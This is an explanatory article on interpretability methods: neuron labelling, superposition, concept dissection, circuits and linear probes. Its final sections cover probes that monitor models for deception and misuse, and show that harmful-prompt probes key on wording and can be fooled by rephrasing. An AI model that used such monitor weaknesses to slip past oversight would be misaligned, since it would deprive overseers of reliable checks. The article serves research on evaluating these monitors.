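# Explaining Neural Network Internals: Hand-Written Rules and Learned Probes

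## What does it mean to explain a network's internals?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and training sets the numbers, called weights, that govern that arithmetic. Developers design the training process, but they don't need to understand the procedure that the trained network follows, and they almost never do, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. Interpretability research tries to recover that procedure from the network's intermediate computations. Anyone who has the weights can easily record every intermediate number for any input, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean and to check whether that explanation is right.

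### Activations, units and circuits

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, and its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at one position. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the residual stream after layer i is

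r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the attention output, m(i) is the MLP output and r(0) is the token's starting vector. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Inside the MLP block, the vector expands, typically to four times its width, passes through a nonlinear function one coordinate at a time, and shrinks back. A neuron is one coordinate of the expanded vector, and it fires when its value is positive, as defined in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 239,616 such neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026). The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own learned pattern of which positions to draw on. Some heads attend to the neighbouring token, some follow grammatical dependencies,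 and some pick out rare words. A unit is any internal part that somebody wants to explain, such as a neuron or a head.

Units act together in circuits, which are sets of connected units that carry out an identifiable computation, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". To test a proposed circuit, Arora and colleagues fix every unit outside it at that unit's average value over a dataset and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call this fraction the circuit's faithfulness, where 0 means no better than averaging every unit and 1 means as good as the intact model. They also fix the circuit's own units at their averages and leave the rest of the model intact, which should give a fraction near 0 if the circuit is complete. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures.

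### Why one neuron responds to several things

The obvious way to explain a network, writing down what each neuron detects, quickly becomes difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several kinds of input with nothing evident in common. Attention heads have the same problem.

The usual account of this begins with the idea that a network represents a property of its input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any one neuron. Researchers call such a property a feature. The activation vector is then a weighted sum,

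h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

where each f is the strength of a feature on this input and each w is its direction. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some directions overlap, a condition known as superposition, and a single neuron will then pick up a share of many features.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the smallest case to show why such a crowded code can still work. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value signals the first feature, and a negative value signals the second. The code fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently on 5% of inputs, this happens once in 400 inputs. A decoder that reads the positive part as f₁ and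 the negative part as f₂ then recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers only 50%, however rare the features are, so the information may still be present when a linear decoder does badly.

Shi and colleagues distinguish two causes of polysemantic neurons, feature directions that overlap and feature directions that don't line up with individual neurons. If two features lie exactly along two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. A polysemantic neuron therefore shows that the neuron axes are the wrong coordinates for these features, but does not by itself show that the features overlap.

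Neurons are also a better starting point than researchers long assumed. Earlier comparisons used the MLP block's output, after the wide vector shrinks back. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, their circuits were about 100 times smaller, and with a better method of scoring each neuron's influence they were as small as circuits built from learned features. This result shows how few neurons a task needs, but a neuron that matters for verb agreement may still fire on quite different things elsewhere.

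### Two questions to ask of any explanation

Explanations of a network's internals differ in how they are expressed and in who or what produced them. An explanation can be expressed in symbols that a person can read or in learned weights that a computer has to run. Dividing explanations into hand-written rules and learned probes conflates these two distinctions.

| Produced by | In symbols | In weights |
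|---|---|---|
| A person | A concept list, a text pattern, a short program | Weights set by hand to imitate part of a network |
| A search or a training procedure | A logical formula that a search selects from many candidates | A linear probe, a feature dictionary |
| A language model | A sentence or a rule about a unit | An activation vector computed from a sentence |

A rule is an explicit symbolic statement of when a unit is active or what it does. People can write rules by hand, but a program can also find them by trying combinations such as "water OR river" and keeping whichever best matches a unit's firing. Language models can write them too. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, about 300,000 in total. Weights can also be set by hand instead of learned. Sharkey and colleagues report that Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested their understanding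 of a curve detector in an image network by replacing its parts with simple handcrafted ones.

Many explanations are part learned and part symbolic. In a linear probe the weights are learned, but a person usually chose the concept and the labels. A verbalizer is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them in English, which is symbolic but imprecise. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, quote one of GPT-4's descriptions, "mentions of pizza and related food items", and ask whether it covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. For GPT-4's descriptions about spelling, they avoided this ambiguity by using a text-matching program to decide which strings qualified.

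### A unit that seems to detect colour words

A hypothetical unit fires on four out of ten snippets of text. Each of those four gives the colour of an object, such as "a red door" or "a violet sky". The proposed rule "contains a colour word" matches all four, but it also matches "Mr Brown rang twice" and "the offer came out of the blue", on which the unit does not fire. The other four snippets contain no colour word, and the unit does not fire on them either.

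Treat the rule as a prediction and the unit's firing as the truth:

- Precision is the share of the rule's matches on which the unit fires: 4/6, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the unit's firings that the rule matches: 4/4, or 1.0.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of snippets where both hold, divided by the number where at least one does: 4/6, or 0.67.

The rule is too broad, which recall alone would not show. A rule that is too narrow has high precision but low recall. For example, "contains the word red" would match one snippet, for a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25. Some papers treat the unit as the prediction and the concept as the truth, which swaps precision and recall, so figures from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

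AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Of the 24 pairs of one firing and one silent snippet, the colour rule ranks 16 correctly and ties on 8, which gives 20/24, or 0.83. Adding 990 snippets with no colour word and no firing leaves precision at 0.67 but raises AUC to 0.999, because almost every negative example is now easy to rank. Real units are often silent on nearly all text, so this matters in practice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took correct labels for a range of units, added an equal number of wrong ones at random, and checked whether each metric's score dropped. Recall never dropped, and AUC dropped perceptibly for only 59% of units, compared with more than 99% for IoU.

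GPT-2 XL has a real neuron much like the invented one. GPT-4 labelled it "color-related words". Huang and colleagues found that it fires on "violet and pink" but misses "magenta", and that it also fires in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. Across 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored best by the original method, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. To build one, a researcher would first choose the concept, then label the six colour snippets as positive and fit weights across a whole layer. Ten snippets would be far too few, because with thousands of activations to weight, a fit would almost certainly succeed for any labels. A good probe would show that colour words, including "Mr Brown", can be read from the layer, because other units can carry information that this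 one lacks. It would reveal little about the unit itself. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between working out what role a given component plays and finding the component that plays a chosen role.

Training a feature dictionary requires no labels. It produces a large set of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, plus an error term. For "a red door", the sum might be 2.1 times direction 17, plus 0.6 times direction 402, plus error. Suppose direction 17 is active on the four snippets that describe a coloured object and has a large component along the unit in question. That would account for the unit's firing more exactly than the rule did, but the dictionary would not include the label "colour". Someone still has to look at where direction 17 is active and write a label, which has a precision and a recall like any other rule.

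### Three tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness, in the broad sense, is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, and they list several explanations that looked convincing but later proved false. There are three main ways to check whether an explanation is faithful.

A **prediction** test checks whether the explanation predicts the unit's activations on new inputs. The colour-word arithmetic is one example. Such tests are easy to run, but they show only what accompanies the unit's firing, and a network can encode something that it never uses.

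**Intervention** tests whether deliberately changing an activation changes the network's behaviour as the explanation predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes its standard from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and a feature that appears to stand for Texas becomes active before it answers. When the experimenters suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered Sacramento. A wrong explanation could easily have failed this test. One reservation is that the features came from a substitute model trained to imitate the original, though the experimenters measured the effect in the original.

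**Claim checking** tests whether each separate claim in an explanation is true. It applies mainly to free-text explanations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split verbalizers' output into single claims and compare each with the text the network had read. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbalizer gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. This comparison can show whether claims about the input are true. No ground truth exists for claims about the network's computation, so *How robust are natural language autoencoders* grades claims as "plausible" rather than "true".

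An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. GPT-4's neuron descriptions had some success at predicting when neurons fire, but almost none at locating what the model uses when Huang and colleagues also tested them by intervention. In one version of the test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while selected neurons are held at the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should become 2001. Neurons chosen for their high-scoring descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen neurons on most tasks, with numbers as the exception. Neurons chosen simply for firing on the relevant tokens did far better, which shows that the test could detect effects.

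The gap between prediction and truth is widest for verbalizers. Lek and colleagues gave a reader model only the explanations from four publicly released verbalizers. It answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the hidden source text correctly, yet that text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the explanations' claims. These verbalizers are part of natural language autoencoders, in which a second model must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text. The verbalizer is rewarded when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, whether or not the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes starting one such verbalizer on deliberately bad guesses. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it ended up capturing 0.68 of the variation in activations, against 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge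 model found 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6%. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

An explanation can also pass an intervention test and still contain false claims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending "had to grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's text pointed to a planned rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in that text to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The theme described in the text was therefore causally connected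 to the output, but the same text also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and someone in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

The results can also diverge during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around what an auditor would want to know, such as whether a hint had misled the model or whether the model had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some of the auditing scores got worse with extended training.

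## How do hand-written concept lists and tests work?

One way to explain a network is to write a symbolic vocabulary by hand and then search for the statements in it that best match the network. The vocabulary may be a list of concepts, a set of logical operators or a test for a single pattern. A program usually does the search.

### Rules extracted from small networks

In the 1990s, researchers mostly tried to turn a whole network into if-then rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle reviewed these efforts in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). According to *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011), they classified methods partly by how much of the network's inner structure each one uses. Decompositional methods wrote rules for each hidden and output unit, while pedagogical methods treated the network as a black box and learned rules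 from its outputs.

Decompositional methods are closer to today's interpretability research, but they depended on simple networks. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), they assumed a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Craven and Shavlik noted in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that several of them treated each hidden unit as an on-off switch, and that this kind of method typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

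Craven and Shavlik's own method, Trepan, was pedagogical. It grows a decision tree that imitates the network, and it avoids running short of data deep in the tree by generating artificial examples for the network to classify. Each branching point tests whether at least m of n conditions hold. Trepan next expands the tree at the point where reach × (1 − fidelity) is largest. Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a point, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. On four datasets, trees with at most 15 branching points agreed with the network on 86% to 96% of test examples. For heart disease, the extracted tree was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. However, the networks had at most 40 hidden units and took at most 64 named features as input.

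Sequences need a different form of rule. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a state vector forward. A finite automaton has a limited number of states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. A learning algorithm called L* tests which strings the network accepts and uses the results to propose an automaton. To find errors in the proposal, Weiss and colleagues divided the network's state space into regions, compared the automaton with this simplified version of the network, and ran the full network wherever the two disagreed. Each disagreement showed either that the automaton was wrong or that a region had to be divided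 further.

For networks trained on random languages with three symbols and ten states, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on more than 99% of strings on average, even strings of 1,000 symbols. The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted "25.net". Weiss and colleagues could not find a small automaton that matched this network. When the extraction ran out of time, their best candidate had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

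Neither approach carried over well to transformers. L* does not tolerate noise and becomes extremely slow on complicated behaviour. A transformer also has no fixed-size state vector to divide into regions, because each position can draw on all the earlier ones. A black-box tree doesn't depend on the architecture, but a language model's input is a long string of tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, not a few dozen named features. Even a tree that matched the model perfectly would reveal nothing about individual units. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) concludes that rules extracted from deep networks can become very complicated and that rule extraction is very hard to scale to complex inputs.

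### Matching units to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took on a narrower problem, which was to find the concept on a list that best matches a given unit. They studied convolutional image networks, in which each unit produces an activation map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responds at each place in the image. The procedure is as follows:

1. Assemble images with labels that mark where each concept appears, usually pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues merged several datasets into one, called Broden, and tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
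2. Run the images through the network and find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above that level. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Compute the IoU between the unit's mask and each concept's mask across the dataset. Give the unit the best-matching label if the IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the mask for "lamp" covers 150, and the two share 50. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. This would be a good score in practice. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page include units with scores from 0.087 to 0.293.

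The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two masks of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. But the 0.5% cut-off also limits scores. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely inside it can reach an IoU of only 0.1.

Human ratings are a better guide to label quality. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The figures were 37% and 82% in the first layer, because Broden had too few concepts for simple colours and textures.

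Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are worth labelling. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the units but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so units in this network matched human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions did.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

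Some units respond to a mixture of things that no single label covers. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas instead, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and scored them by IoU in the same way. The search built each formula from concepts and operators that people supplied.

Mu and Andreas could not try every formula, because there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten concepts from the 1,105 they used, even before choosing operators. They used a beam search, which extends the best formulas found so far by one concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. This can miss the best formula if its shorter versions score badly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended the method to explain separate ranges of a unit's activation and proved that its faster search still finds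 the best formula within the beam.

Mu and Andreas tested the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another image network. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, which is 68% higher but still low. For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula added pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts, excluded football fields and railings, and reached 0.17. This suggests the unit detects sports fields in general.

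The formulas also helped Mu and Andreas distinguish units that respond to a broad concept from units that respond to several unrelated ones. They inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic.

They then applied the method to a small language network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron fired when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated the units with the best-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, accuracy tended to be lower on such inputs (a correlation of −0.60), because the formulas that fitted well described crude shortcuts. A unit that matches a simple rule may therefore indicate a flaw in the network.

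Both methods need data already labeled for every concept. For images, the labels are pixel masks, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that the methods mainly suit convolutional networks. For text, a short program can often supply the labels.

### Tests for heads and neurons in language models

The simplest hand-written tests check for a fixed pattern of attention. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one, so the test averages its attention to that token. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to "B" and makes it a more likely next token.

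*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by two scores measured on random tokens, one for an attention pattern called prefix matching and one for copying. Because the tokens are random, grammar and meaning can't explain the pattern. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3 on prefix matching, and some scored as high as 0.98.

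A head with a high score may also do other things. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass both tests and also help with translation. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) concludes that the important heads in OPT-66B do much more than match and copy. The pattern also does not show why a head developed. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the highest prefix-matching score in a randomly initialised model rose from 0.076 to 0.122 when the experimenters gave the model information about previous tokens from a partly trained one. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads tend towards prefix matching before any training.

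Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, wrote tests for neurons. They first narrowed the set of neurons by comparing five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random weights. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its closest counterparts in the other copies exceeded a random baseline by at least 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

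After inspecting many of these neurons, they wrote several hundred tests, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. Each test's score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation v that it accounts for:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) · var(v | test false) + β · var(v | test true)] / var(v),

where β is the share of tokens that pass the test. The score is 1 if the test result fully determines the activation and 0 if it carries no information about the neuron's average activation.

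The most common family of neurons responds to one particular word or part of a word. Other families respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues also applied their tests to neurons' effects on the output, and found one neuron that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Topics were the hardest to test for, and many interpretable neurons remained uncategorized. The families therefore cover only some of the universal neurons, which made up 1.3% of the neurons in the model.

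Coverage was much higher for a single narrow task. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, and linear probes trained on it could read the answer only from layer 16 onwards. For each operation, they took the 200 most influential neurons in each of these later layers, 3,200 in total, and plotted their activations against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron, for example, fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range.

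Nikankin and colleagues sorted these patterns into types by eye. A program then compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with each type's prompts, and assigned the neuron to a type if the overlap exceeded 60%. This classified 91% of the neurons. Partly from switching off one type of neuron at a time, the researchers concluded that the model adds up many such rough rules and has no general algorithm for arithmetic. However, the 91% doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy these neurons account for. The researchers also derived the types from the model's own neurons, and a neuron that passes the 60% threshold may also do other things.

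### A circuit worked out by hand

The standard example of a hand-analysed circuit is the one GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. The model tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out this procedure.

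| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Pass information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Send the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the final token and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
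| Name mover | At the final token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over the copying if the name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on the sentence but replaced one head's contribution along one route with its contribution for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank, that route mattered. After finding the name movers this way, they looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on. They also tested each role separately where they could. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared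 with less than 20% for an average head.

They then checked the whole circuit in three ways. In the intact model, the average gap between the two names was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

- **Faithfulness.** With every other head fixed at its average for sentences with unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the gap.
- **Minimality.** For every head in the circuit, there was some condition in which removing it changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size.
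- **Completeness.** Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets where the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap.

The failed completeness test shows that the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out or describes incorrectly. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only when they switched off all the name movers and the gap fell by just 5%.

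The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

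The largest omission from the circuit is the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left intact in their main experiments. The model could not do the task when they switched off every MLP block after the first. Some MLP neurons may do the same work as the circuit's attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues later found MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the previous token, as some of those heads do, and they warn that such redundancy complicates experiments that switch parts off. They also cite evidence that MLP layers help models compensate for damage, so the backup heads are probably not peculiar to this task.

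The circuit also explains an average preference between two names rather than every answer. "Mary" outscored "John" in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' examples, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small was only 79.7% accurate on that paper's version of the task.

The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test for automated interpretability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and refers to published work for the list of heads. According to that answer, the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the score of "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads act on the name movers' attention, and their account is specific enough to show that the answer is wrong.

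### What a list written in advance can miss

The main objection to these methods is that they find only what their authors thought of. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it detects something Broden doesn't include. Mu and Andreas found a unit that detects vertical rails, but Broden has no such label, so the search returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Gurnee and colleagues tested for previous-token neurons only after coming across one, and the tests then found many more. Looking at examples does not fully solve the problem. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that people who do this tend to miss rules about absent words or word counts.

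A concept on a list has a fixed meaning, so researchers can't redefine it afterwards to fit a unit. "Water" refers to the same pixels whichever network is being studied, which allowed Bau and colleagues to compare networks and find more distinct concept detectors in ResNet than in AlexNet. Failures are also visible, because when nothing on the list fits, the result is a low score or an unclassified neuron, such as the 9% that Nikankin and colleagues could not assign to a type.

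When the list lacks the right concept, a unit often gets a wrong label instead of obviously failing to match. For example, one unit responded to many kinds of sports fields but matched "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, enough to pass Bau and colleagues' threshold. A high score can also mislead. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's language network had a formula with an IoU of 0.586, far above most others, but the formula required little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of a few words from the second. Nearly every example meets those conditions. A rule that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the unit fires, so it scores well for any unit that fires often. Mu and Andreas labelled this neuron "unclear" despite its score. Comparing each formula's score with that of an always-true rule would expose such cases automatically.

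## What does a linear probe show?

A concept list can only match units to descriptions written in advance. A linear probe also starts from a concept a person chose, but training finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts it, so the researcher doesn't need to know which units carry the information. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began in 2016 as a way to find out what a weighted sum can recover at each layer, and researchers have since adapted probes to monitor models for misuse and deception. In both uses, researchers can easily conclude too much from a probe's accuracy.

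### Training a probe

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes in a fairly typical way:

1. They chose a layer and a position. They took the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 and averaged it over the tokens of the model's response. Other researchers take only the last token of a text.
2. They collected labelled activations. GPT-4o labelled responses from role-playing scenarios as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones.
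3. They fitted the weights. A probe's score for an activation x is w·x + b. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and looks for the w and b that make the correct labels most probable.
4. They tested the probe by AUC on data that they had not used for fitting.

A simpler way to get w is to take the difference of class means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for positive examples and μ₀ the average for negative ones. This ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant accounts for this with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance. If the class means differ by 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference of means gives these directions weights of 1 and 0.1. The discriminant divides by the variances and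 gives weights of 1 and 1,000. The second direction gets more weight because it separates the class means by ten standard deviations, while the first separates them by only one.

Regularization penalizes large weights, usually by adding λ‖w‖² to the error that training minimizes. A penalty is often necessary because, when there are fewer examples than coordinates, many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly. For the discriminant, regularizing means adding λ to every variance before dividing. With λ = 0.1, the weights in the example change from 1 and 1,000 to about 0.9 and 1.0. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

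Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probes across this whole range in three instruction-tuned models. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per coordinate. At that λ, their AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

People draw three different conclusions from figures like these:

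- The information is present, meaning that the activations contain enough to predict the property.
- The network represents it linearly, meaning that the property has a direction of its own and is not just something that a weighted sum can recover.
- The network uses it, meaning that a change to this part of the activation would change what the network does.

An accurate probe is direct evidence only that the information is present in the layer, which is a weak claim. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a layer has lost nothing from its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, in which case the probe, rather than the network, has computed the answer.

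### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns, rather than from the model's representations. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict each word's part of speech. They also made a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

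A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

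Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer making individual words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels keep the network's own information out of the control task. Activations encode which word is present, so a probe that is good at extracting word identity will also do well on the control task. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on a control task and so looked unselective, which contradicted the paper's other experiments.

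Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed to test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

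A control task with random labels can rule out memorization, but a probe that detects something correlated with the target property would be just as selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself.

### Probes that detect wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem can be in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using one dataset of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences, on the same prompts. Most of these classifiers scored above 95%, though a few scored as low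 as 84%.

A text-only baseline like this one shows that the task can be done without any understanding of harm, so high accuracy is no evidence of such understanding. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words. To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had therefore learned the phrasing of requests in the malicious datasets. Individual words mattered too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

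When Wang and colleagues asked the models themselves whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on two malicious and two harmless datasets. The relevant information was somewhere in the network, but the probe's training data did not favor it over an easier cue.

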